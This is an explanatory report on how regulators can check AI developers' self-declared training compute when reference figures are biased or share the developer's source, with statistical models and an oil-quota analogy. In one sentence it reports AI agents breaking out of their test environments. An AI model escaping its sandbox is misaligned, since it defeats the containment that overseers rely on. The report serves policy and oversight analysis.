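# Checking self-reported AI training compute when official reference data are unreliable

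## Who declares training compute, to whom, and under which rules

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train an artificial intelligence model, which means adjusting the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it does well on its training data. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is a total measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A cluster of chips running at a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second would need 10^5 seconds, a little over a day, to perform 10^25 FLOP. In practice it would need longer, because no cluster runs at its peak for a whole training run.

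Since 2023, several governments have used such totals to decide which developers have special duties. The duties begin at a compute threshold, the best-known one in the European Union's AI Act being 10^25 FLOP. The developer adds up its own operations and reports or files the total, called the declared figure. The overseer, which in the EU is the European Commission's AI Office, must judge whether that figure is true. If it cannot measure a training run, it has to compare the declared figure with a reference figure, such as an outside researcher's estimate, a chip sales statistic or an electricity total. A reference figure is most useful when it rests on independent data, which the developer neither supplies nor controls. A grid operator's meter reading comes close to being independent, but the developer's own statement of its electricity use does not, even after a ministry has printed it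 in an official table.

### Why laws count operations

What lawmakers care about is what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give four reasons for the choice. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a regularity that researchers describe with so-called scaling laws. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts and knows it before release, whereas a test of abilities needs a finished model. Third parties, such as the companies that rent out computing capacity, could potentially check the amount without seeing the developer's secrets. And compute costs money, so a high threshold leaves small developers alone. (The study puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly 7 million dollars, on an estimate from 2024.)

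Training compute is a loose proxy for a model's capability, and the study acknowledges that it is getting looser. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Some recent models gain much of their performance by computing longer when they answer a question, and others learn from text that earlier models produced, which makes it unclear whose compute to count. The researcher Sara Hooker has objected that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither the European nor the American threshold has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues largely agree about smaller models, but reply that the AI Act also lets the Commission cover such models on the basis of their capabilities and impact. They would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces,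 likewise describes the threshold as an initial value that should be adjusted as the technology changes.

The third of the four reasons matters most for whether declarations are true, but it is also the least secure. According to the study's summary, third parties "can potentially verify" compute. In the chapter on verification, however, Erben and colleagues write that an authority can check providers' disclosures only by triangulation, because direct verification would require the authority, or someone it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

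### The EU regime, step by step

The AI Act divides general-purpose AI models, those that can competently do a wide range of tasks, into two tiers. For the lower tier, the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) summarises the test as at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, an ability to generate language, images or video, and competence across distinct tasks. The compute threshold is indicative, with possible exceptions on either side. The guidelines also include rules for counting compute and allow a 30% margin of error in estimates.

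The upper tier consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, governs entry. A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision, whatever the FLOP count.

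Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider (the Act's word for the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the condition. The provider may also argue that its model, despite meeting the condition, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but this argument does not change the compute figure.

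Erben and colleagues identified six moments in the development of a large model at which a provider could be said to "know". The earliest is the planning of the infrastructure, 3 to 12 months before training, when the estimate is very uncertain. The last is the end of training, when the total is certain but comes too late for prevention. They recommend the moment when the developer commits its machines to the run, from a few days to two weeks before the start. By then a developer can supply the size and type of its cluster, the utilisation it expects (the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the run will achieve), its method of estimation, and minimum and maximum durations. This is advice from outside experts, not the Commission's position. If providers follow it, however, the first figure they declare to the Commission will be a forecast. The run then typically takes two to six months,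 and Article 52 does not itself require a second notification with the final total.

The duty to demonstrate falls only on a provider that estimates its model's training compute at above 10^25 FLOP. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24, whether honestly or not, has nothing to notify and therefore nothing to demonstrate.

That provider must still draw up technical documentation under Article 53, which applies to providers of general-purpose models in both tiers, and give relevant parts to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the required contents. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. For models under the threshold, the declared compute figure is in this documentation, so the AI Office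 sees it only if it asks. A provider that does not know its energy consumption may base that entry on its computational resources. The energy entry is then not an independent check, because it will agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is wrong.

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to demand from a provider the documentation or any further information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. "Any further information" is broad enough to include cluster logs, invoices or the inputs to a compute calculation, but the provider still selects and sends them.

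If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention the chips, the data centre or the cluster's operating records. An evaluator with full access could count the model's parameters and measure its performance, but could only infer training compute from these. A law firm's account on Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people under the amended Act's Article 75a, which applies to certain AI systems within the Office's exclusive competence. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives a similar power over the providers of general-purpose models.

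The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, one ground for a fine is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, whether intentionally or through negligence. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove fraud, but it does have to show that a figure is incorrect, which requires a more reliable figure to compare it with.

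Designation partly avoids this difficulty. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody notified, it can designate the model on its own initiative. Under the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can use a FLOP count or infer compute from a combination of estimated cost, training time and energy consumption. Other criteria include the number of parameters and the size of the data set. The Commission can therefore act on a reasonable estimate without establishing the exact total. Designation classifies the model as one with systemic risk and brings the duties that follow, but a fine for a false figure would still require proof that the figure was false.

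### The first requests for information

Providers have had to comply with these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

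The AI Office used those powers within the month, though accounts disagree on the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026, and the account on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because the 24th was a Monday and the 29th a Saturday, and because Mätzler's firm represents providers before the regulator. The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, an agency report that names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

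None of the published accounts of the EU's requests to AI developers mentions training compute. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring of models after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests came after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, which may explain the choice of subjects.

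The requests are not public and may include a question about compute. Mätzler reports that the Office expected providers to have checked the criteria for both tiers and drafted their documentation, which must include the compute figure. He also reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Office must therefore have had some view of which providers belonged in the upper tier before it sent the requests. For models that providers had notified because of their compute, that view started from the providers' own totals.

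### American laws: declaring a figure or deciding in private

A law can set a compute threshold without requiring developers to declare their compute. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report with each new model. The transparency report must include details such as release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not include compute. Each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. If the state suspects a mistake, it would first have to obtain a compute figure, because the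 developer has not had to file one. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required reports on the existence and location of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP per second and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), networking above 100 gigabits per second. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines. A cluster at the reporting threshold needs about 12 days at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations, so the cluster reports would have covered most places where a reportable run could finish within a few weeks. The government could then have compared each reported training figure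 with the available capacity, although companies supplied both numbers. The White House revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company had reason to mislead.

### Self-reporting without a meter

Ansari (April 2026) finds more broadly that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported compute. None has an independent technical mechanism to verify that a reported amount is accurate, that developers have disclosed all relevant runs, or that nobody has avoided a threshold, for instance by splitting one training run across several reporting boundaries.

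The finding fits the EU best. In the US, as Ansari also notes, the federal reporting duty had already ended. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with developers, without a statutory mandate, so the UK has hardly any compulsory declarations to verify. The three jurisdictions are alike more in lacking an instrument to verify declared compute than in having developers report it.

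Later developments do not change the finding for the EU. The July 2026 consolidation of the Act added no power over training hardware to Articles 91 and 92. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not depend on providers' statements about their most advanced models. This is a move towards independence in assessing how models behave, but a test environment does not record how many operations went into training a model months earlier. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions. Either might bring in evidence about compute from someone other than the provider's management, but neither measures compute directly.

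### Two questions that need different evidence

According to Erben and colleagues, a provider can break the rules by reporting less compute than it used or by leaving out a large training run altogether. An overseer therefore has to check whether each declared amount is true and whether any run is undeclared.

The first question concerns a known run. The overseer has a model, a date, a cluster and a compute figure, and it can ask for the inputs behind the figure and compare them with other evidence about the same machines over the same weeks. The second question concerns any other runs the developer might have done. No document from the developer can settle it, because a complete and accurate file on one run does not rule out a second run in another data centre. The overseer has to start with a list of who controls enough chips to train a model above the threshold, and then ask what those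 chips were used for. That requires information about companies that have declared nothing, many of them outside its jurisdiction. The study cites an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

The two questions overlap when developers train a model in stages. Suppose a developer correctly declares a first run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP but does not mention a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP that it later used to train the same model. A check of the declared run would find no error, although the model's cumulative total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

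## How a check against inaccurate figures fails

Suppose the overseer checks the declared figure for one known run against a second figure, perhaps an outside researcher's estimate, and the two differ. Either the declaration is false or the reference figure is wrong, and the overseer can't tell which from the size of the gap alone. It also needs to know how large the reference's errors usually are, whether they tend to be too high or too low, and what causes them.

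### A model of the check

A small model makes these questions precise. It is an original illustration, not a procedure that any authority uses, and its inputs are assumptions. A developer uses T operations and declares D. The overseer holds a reference R, which equals T multiplied by a bias and a random error:

R = T × b × e^(σZ)

The bias b is constant. At b = 1 the reference is as likely to be too high as too low, and at b = 0.7 it is typically 30% too low. Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve, and σ (sigma) sets the usual size of the random error. This kind of error, called lognormal, suits estimates that multiply several uncertain inputs, because it is as likely to double the reference as to halve it. The overseer flags the developer when R/D exceeds a tolerance k.

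The overseer can make two mistakes. It can accept a false declaration, which is a missed violation, or flag a true one, which is a false alarm. *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes the same two mistakes in testing products against a limit. It calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, because it depends on the consequences. Similarly, an overseer can use statistics to work out how often each value of k would lead to each kind of mistake, but not to decide which kind it should prefer.

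In this example, a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but declares 0.95 × 10^25, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. If the reference has no bias and falls within a factor of 2 of the truth in 95% of cases, σ is about 0.35. For an honest developer, D equals T, so R/D reflects only random error and exceeds e^(1.645 × 0.35), or about 1.78, in 5% of cases. An overseer willing to flag 5% of honest developers therefore sets k at 1.78.

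For the dishonest developer, T/D is 1.58. R/D exceeds 1.78 only if random error pushes the reference up by a further 13% or more, which happens about 37% of the time. In the other 63% of cases, the overseer misses the breach, even though the developer used 50% more compute than the threshold allows.

The table repeats the calculation for other tolerances and other references.

| Reference | Tolerance k | Honest developers flagged | Chance of catching the breach |
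|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.35, no bias | 1.78 | 5% | 37% |
| σ = 0.35, no bias | 1.34 | 20% | 68% |
| σ = 0.35, no bias | 2.26 | 1% | 15% |
| σ = 0.35, runs 30% low | 1.78 | 0.4% | 9% |
| σ = 0.1, no bias | 1.18 | 5% | over 99% |
| σ = 0.35, no bias | 10 | almost none | almost none |

The first three rows use the same reference, and only the tolerance changes. Honest and dishonest developers produce overlapping values of R/D, so lowering k catches more dishonest developers but also flags more honest ones. Only a better reference improves both rates. Erben and colleagues would count a tenfold mismatch between a provider's own two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. If the check here uses the same threshold (k = 10), the chance of catching this breach is below one in a million.

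### Random error

With a σ of 0.35, the check is reliable only against large understatements. If the overseer accepts flagging 5% of honest developers, it will catch a dishonest one 95% of the time only if T is at least about 3.2 times D. A developer that declares 0.95 × 10^25 would be caught that often only if it had used at least about 3 × 10^25.

More measurements reduce random error. If an overseer averages n independent references on a logarithmic scale, the error of the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. About twelve references of the quality assumed here would reduce it from 0.35 to 0.1 and raise the chance of catching the breach above 99%.

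An overseer will seldom have twelve independent estimates of one training run. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with an easier case, in which an AI provider may misreport the number of tokens, the small units of text for which its customers pay. The paper treats the audit as a sequential hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps adding observations until they support a decision. Observations are plentiful because the provider bills for text all the time. The paper also assumes that a trusted auditor can see the probabilities from which the model picks each next token. A training run happens only once, and the usual reference figures for it are much less direct evidence than those probabilities.

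### Bias

A reference that is 30% too low cuts the chance of catching the breach from 37% to 9%. The overseer may well not notice, because the false alarm rate also falls, from 5% to 0.4%, and fewer complaints from honest developers can look like an improvement. If the overseer knew about the bias, it could divide every reference by 0.7 and restore the 37% chance. The OIML guide assumes that users have already made such corrections for every significant systematic effect they recognise, so its methods offer no protection against a bias that nobody has recognised.

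Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much either. In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that adding subjects to a study does not reduce bias. In the model, a check against twelve references that all run 30% low detects the breach 26% of the time, compared with over 99% for twelve unbiased references. Some breaches would go undetected however many biased references were used. If a developer used 1.3 × 10^25 and declared 0.95 × 10^25, the average of the biased references would approach 0.91 × 10^25 as more were added. This is slightly below the declaration, so the false figure would look like a cautious overestimate.

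A bias in the other direction harms honest developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an operator might report a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the counting rule excludes repeated operations, the report is true, but a reference that counts every operation has a bias of 1.5. With a σ of 0.35, the overseer would flag 31% of honest developers who train this way. With a σ of 0.1 and the matching tolerance of 1.18, it would flag over 99% of them. The more precise instrument makes this worse because the overseer sets a tighter tolerance around the wrong quantity. The OIML guide covers only quantities defined closely enough to have an essentially unique true value, and training compute has such a value only under a fixed counting rule.

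### Common-source error

So far the random error and the bias have been unrelated to the declaration. Now suppose the dishonest developer's run lasts 90 days, but its technical report gives the length as 57. An outside analyst counts the chips correctly from satellite images and delivery records, looks up their peak speed and assumes a sensible utilisation, but takes the duration from the technical report. The analyst's estimate is 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, exactly what the developer declared. Three of the four inputs were independent and correct, but the false duration introduced the whole understatement into the reference figure.

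A likelihood ratio measures how much such agreement changes the odds of a violation. It is the probability of the evidence if the declaration is false, divided by its probability if the declaration is true. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the baseline example, an independent reference stays within the tolerance in 63% of cases when the developer has committed the breach and in 95% when the developer is honest. The likelihood ratio of agreement is 0.63/0.95, or about 0.67, so agreement lowers the odds of a violation by only a third. With a σ of 0.1, the ratio would be about 0.002, and agreement would nearly rule out this breach.

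If the reference figure R is derived from the developer's declared figure D, so that R equals D times a random error, the two agree within the tolerance 95% of the time whether or not the developer is honest. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95 = 1, and agreement, however close, does not change the odds that the developer is honest. A flag does not change them either, because it reflects only the analyst's random error.

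Medical statisticians face this problem when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. In the FDA's words, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the new test detects 80% of infected patients, while the older test detects only 50% but never flags a healthy person. If the two tests err independently, comparing them gives the correct 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. The comparison counts infected patients whom both tests miss as healthy, so these shared errors do not lower the new test's measured detection rate.

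Erben and colleagues suggest comparing several estimates of the same training run. This makes under-reporting harder, though they concede that it would not detect fraudulent reporting, since the provider supplies the inputs. The comparison can expose arithmetic mistakes and careless lies, but a developer that has decided on a false total can work backwards to a chip count, duration and energy figure that all fit it.

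An overseer cannot detect a common-source error from its own record of agreements and disagreements. According to the FDA, likelihood ratios for a test cannot be computed when the subjects' true condition is unknown, and the ratios above can be computed only because the model assumes T. To find such an error, someone would have to measure a few runs directly. When a trustworthy standard exists but is too costly to use on everyone, the FDA's guidance describes applying it to every case in which two tests disagree and to a random sample of cases in which they agree. For compute, the random sample matters most, because a developer whose false figure has entered the reference data will be among the agreements.

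### Several references with a shared origin

Overseers often respond to an unreliable reference by looking for more references. How much this helps depends on how far their errors move together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally accurate sources whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, the equivalent number is

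n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

The formula gives n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1, because in the second case every source repeats the same error. For values of r in between, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, however many sources the overseer collects.

In the example, five independent references with a σ of 0.35 would raise the chance of catching the breach from 37% to 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the five are equivalent to only 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent references, and the chance rises only to 41%. An overseer that mistakenly treats the five as independent would set the tolerance at 1.29 and flag 21% of honest developers while believing that it flags 5%.

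In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled where such correlations come from and found that the correlation between the pieces of information the experts use plays a central part. Analysts who estimate a training run are likely to share information, since they read the same technical report and borrow the same assumption about utilisation. In one study they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly sales of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and other studies found values between 0.76 and 0.97 in medicine, economics and sport. These figures probably overstate the problem for the formula above, because forecasts also correlate when they are all partly right, and the formula uses only the correlation between their errors. An overseer could estimate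 the correlation between errors only from runs whose true total it knew.

The overseer can also use the formula to decide what to collect next. A sixth reference of the same kind would raise the equivalent number only from 1.19 to 1.20. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) makes the same point about adding an expert who is correlated with those already consulted. A sixth reference with an independent error would raise the equivalent number to 2.19 and the chance of catching the breach from 41% to 61%, provided the overseer gives it proper weight. One meter reading from a grid operator may therefore improve the check more than a dozen further estimates based on the developer's technical report.

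All of this assumes that the references share no bias. If they all derive from the same false statement by the developer, combining them only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong total.

### A developer that knows the reference

The developer in the model chose its declaration without knowing R. If R is a published estimate or an official statistic, the developer can look it up first. With k at 1.78, it can then declare just under 10^25 without being flagged whenever R is below 1.78 × 10^25. If its true total is 1.5 × 10^25, R falls below that level 69% of the time. In the other 31% of cases, a low figure would draw a flag, so the developer can declare the truth instead. The check therefore still produces some compliance, but the overseer never catches a false declaration. Nor could the overseer detect the cheating from its records, which would contain mostly declarations that passed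 and a few flags, all of them false alarms against true declarations.

In this situation the reference may be entirely independent of the developer, such as a figure from a grid operator. But the declaration depends on the reference, so agreement between them is no better evidence that the declaration is accurate than if the developer had supplied both.

If developers match their declarations to the reference, unusually close agreement can reveal it. A reference with a σ of 0.35 would fall within 10% of an honest developer's figure less than a quarter of the time. Five honest declarations in a row would all be that close less than one time in a thousand, so coincidence would be a poor explanation. The overseer could then suspect that developers were copying the reference or that the reference came from them, but could not tell which from the pattern alone. A developer that knows about this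 test can evade it by adding some scatter to its figures.

Secrecy is a partial defence. A developer cannot copy a figure that the overseer obtains only after the declaration is filed. But a developer that knows how the overseer will calculate the figure may be able to predict it closely enough to match it.

A strategic developer can also choose which rule to break. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. This argument does not account for the possibility that some routes may be harder or more expensive than others, or that a violator could spread small violations over several routes. Even so, if an overseer improved its reference data for declared runs but had none for undeclared ones, some developers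 who would have understated a run would leave it undeclared instead.

### When most flags are false

The share of flags that are false depends partly on the share of developers who cheat, which statisticians call the base rate or prevalence, so it can be much higher than the 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose the overseer checks 100 declarations and five are false in the same way as the example. With the baseline reference, it can expect to catch about 1.8 of the five and to flag about 4.8 of the 95 honest developers, so roughly 72% of its flags are false. If only one declaration in 100 is false, the share of false flags rises to 93%. Flags are more often right than wrong only when more than about 12% of declarations are false.

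The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is about 7.4 times as likely under a breach as under an honest declaration (37% against 5%). Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by this ratio gives odds of about 39 to 100, or a probability of 28%. That probability is high enough to justify asking the developer for more documents, but it is a poor basis for a fine. Passing the check changes the probability of a breach even less. Of the declarations that the overseer does not flag, 3.4% are false, compared with 5% of all declarations.

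Greater precision helps here only if the overseer uses some of it to reduce false alarms. With a σ of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate still at 5%, the overseer would catch practically all five violators but also flag almost five honest developers, so about half of its flags would be false. If it raised k from 1.18 to 1.36, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.1%. The overseer would still catch 93% of the violators, and only about one flag in fifty would be false.

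These calculations need a false-alarm rate, which may be unknown for real sources of evidence. Ansari reports that no published study quantifies false positives for detecting AI training from power consumption. It is also unsafe to measure a rate in one setting and use it in another. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated tests scored against imperfect reference data. In theory, the detection rate does not depend on how common the condition is, but he found that the measured rate did once the reference data contained errors. If an overseer measured a detection rate on mostly dishonest declarations, using flawed data as the truth, that rate could be quite wrong for a mostly honest population.

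### Whether a poor reference is better than none

An overseer without measurements of its own can still learn something from a bad reference if the reference's errors are independent of the declaration and the overseer knows roughly how large they are. For example, a reference might be within a factor of 4 of the truth in 95% of cases (a σ of about 0.7). Keeping false alarms at 5% then requires a k of about 3.2, and the overseer catches the example breach only 16% of the time. A flag still roughly triples the odds of a violation. This reference works well against gross violations. The overseer would have a 96% chance of flagging a developer that used 10^26 FLOP and declared 0.95 × 10^25.

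Medical statistics supports the objection up to the same point. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas that remove the distortion caused by an imperfect reference. But *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several correction methods on simulated data and found that all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference depended on each other. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging studies, treats a reference's independence and its accuracy as separate properties. Someone who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent reference, even though such scans miss about a tenth of cases. A rough compute figure from an unconnected source is more useful to an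 overseer than a precise figure that originally came from the developer.

Another argument for weak checks is that they may still deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on a model from cryptography in which a cheater wants above all to remain undetected. The deterrent is the probability of detection multiplied by the harm to the cheater of being caught, so a 16% or even a 9% chance may be enough if that harm is large. The argument is much weaker when the developer can look up the reference figure before it declares its compute, because it then knows whether this check will catch it.

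A poor reference is worse than none when the overseer trusts it too much. If σ is 0.7 but the overseer believes it is 0.35 and sets k at 1.78, it flags 21% of honest developers instead of 5%. An overseer that mistakes the developer's own number for a precise independent reference makes a more serious error. It would conclude from the agreement that the odds of the example breach had fallen about 500-fold, when they had not changed. Without a reference, it would have known that the declaration was unchecked and might have asked for the cluster logs.

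## When overseers relied on wrong official figures: oil, public finance, whaling and plutonium

Oil producers, governments, whaling fleets and a nuclear programme have all declared figures that an overseer had reason to doubt. For oil, public finance and whaling, the figures available for comparison came largely from the declaring parties or people close to them. In the nuclear case, inspectors took their own samples and contradicted the declaration within months.

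### Oil quotas and outside estimates

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and a group of allies led by Russia, known as OPEC+, limit oil production to support the price. Most members have a quota in barrels per day (b/d), and each can gain by misstating its output. Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018), in *OPEC Oil Production Data*, a study from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, point out that a country will declare too little if it wants to hide overproduction and too much if it wants to claim a larger quota. Many OPEC members give the organisation no production data.

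OPEC therefore judges its members by averaging estimates from a panel of trade publishers, consultancies and energy agencies, which it calls secondary sources. *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025) traces the practice to old disputes over how much members said they were producing. The panel starts from exports, which leave almost entirely by tanker, then adds domestic consumption and allows for changes in stocks. Each step has its own errors. A ship's transponder gives its position but not its load, so tracking companies assume a standard volume for each class of tanker. Saudi power stations burn between 300,000 and 650,000 b/d of crude, depending on the season, and the official figure appears two months late.

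Mollet and Al Muhanna interviewed the six organisations then on the panel and found that they all worked in essentially the same way, relying on many of the same kinds of contacts, including officials in the oil ministries and national oil companies whose output they were estimating. Many also consulted one another before publishing, and all could see the others' published figures and revise their own. The study describes the result as "something of an echo chamber". By the earlier formula for dependent sources, six such estimates are equivalent to fewer than six independent ones. Still, the 2016 estimates of OPEC's total output differed by as much as 1.5 million b/d, or nearly 5%, and the interviews revealed no difference in method that could explain the gap.

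These estimates also gained authority as others reused them. The annual *BP Statistical Review of World Energy* took its figures for OPEC members from the OPEC Secretariat, which had taken them from the panel. Academic papers then cited such figures as if they were measurements.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows how much the choice of source can matter. In October 2024 its quota was 2.912 million b/d. S&P Global (2024), whose own Platts survey is on OPEC's panel, collected these figures for the country's crude output that month:

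| Source | Output (million b/d) | Above quota (b/d) |
|---|---|---|
| UAE's own report | 2.914 | 2,000 |
| Average of OPEC's secondary sources | 2.955 | 43,000 |
| FGE, a consultancy | 3.1 to 3.2 | 188,000 to 288,000 |
| International Energy Agency | 3.23 | 318,000 |
| JP Morgan | 3.525 | 613,000 |

The UAE's own figure for October was within 0.1% of its quota. The estimate from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly Western oil-consuming countries, was 11% higher than the UAE's figure. October was typical. In *Cheating in OPEC*, Jennings (2024) calculated average overproduction from January to October as 17,000 barrels a day using the UAE's own reports, 30,000 using the secondary sources and 323,000 using the IEA's data.

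Nobody has established which figure is right. S&P Global's ship-tracking service showed exports averaging 3.6 million b/d over those ten months, not counting any crude that the UAE refined at home. The IEA said its conversations with foreign companies holding stakes in the fields also supported a higher figure. But the tracking company Kpler put October exports at only 2.85 million b/d. Officials at the ministry and at ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, said privately that the high estimates might include condensate, a very light liquid that usually comes from gas production. OPEC quotas do not cover condensate, but producers blend it into their crude, and ship tracking can't show what mixture a tanker carries. Repeated operations cause the same kind of problem when measuring the compute used in a training run.

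OPEC+ relied on its panel of secondary sources and made only Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia declare publicly how they would compensate for overproduction. Some people inside the alliance told S&P Global that politics and market power had affected which countries faced scrutiny, while others said that the secondary sources had not revealed large-scale cheating by the UAE.

### Who chooses the reference

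OPEC's ministers voted on 31 March 2022 to remove the IEA from the panel. Two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, would replace it immediately, according to an OPEC statement quoted by MEES. Delegates accused the IEA of a bias against fossil fuels and objected to its appeals for more production (S&P Global, 2022). A Reuters report carried by Hart Energy attributes the decision to Saudi concern about American influence on the figures.

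Some of the complaints had substance. The IEA had just raised its estimate of past world demand by nearly 800,000 b/d. It had also said that sanctions could cut Russian output by 3 million b/d from April 2022, but in early April the drop was less than 1 million. The IEA replied that political considerations had never affected its assessments, and it began to publish its monthly OPEC+ production figures free of charge. These complaints were about demand and forecasts, but the vote also removed the IEA's estimates of what members had already produced. One person involved in the deliberations also objected to how far the IEA's reports deviated from those of other agencies, but a source that deviates from a panel of closely related estimates may be either wrong or the only one with independent information.

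Keeping the IEA as a source would have made little difference to the UAE's result in 2024. If OPEC had added the IEA's October figure to the other seven, the average would have risen from 2.955 to about 2.989 million b/d, and the apparent overproduction from 43,000 to 77,000 b/d. An average of eight sources gives an outlier only an eighth of the weight, even if it is accurate.

The UAE's departure from OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 provides a rough test of why the estimates differed, because the country no longer had a quota to exceed. Its quota had risen to 3.4 million b/d by 2026, while its capacity was 4.85 million, according to The National's *No more quotas* (2026). If the gap between the secondary sources' estimate and the IEA's had existed only because the UAE was hiding production, it should have closed after the departure. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026)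 gives 3.917 million b/d for September from the secondary sources and 4.4 million from the IEA. The IEA's figure was 12% higher, compared with 9% in October 2024. Differences in method or definition probably explain part of the gap, but the test is weak because the war with Iran had disrupted shipping and the UAE was moving crude by ship-to-ship transfer. ADNOC said the data were wrong but did not supply its own.

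### An outside audit of oil capacity

Each country's quota starts from a baseline that is supposed to reflect how much the country can produce. Members want this figure to be high. PE Media Network gives the example of a country with a baseline of 2 million b/d that can physically produce only 1.8 million. It can promise a cut of 100,000 b/d and still pump at its maximum.

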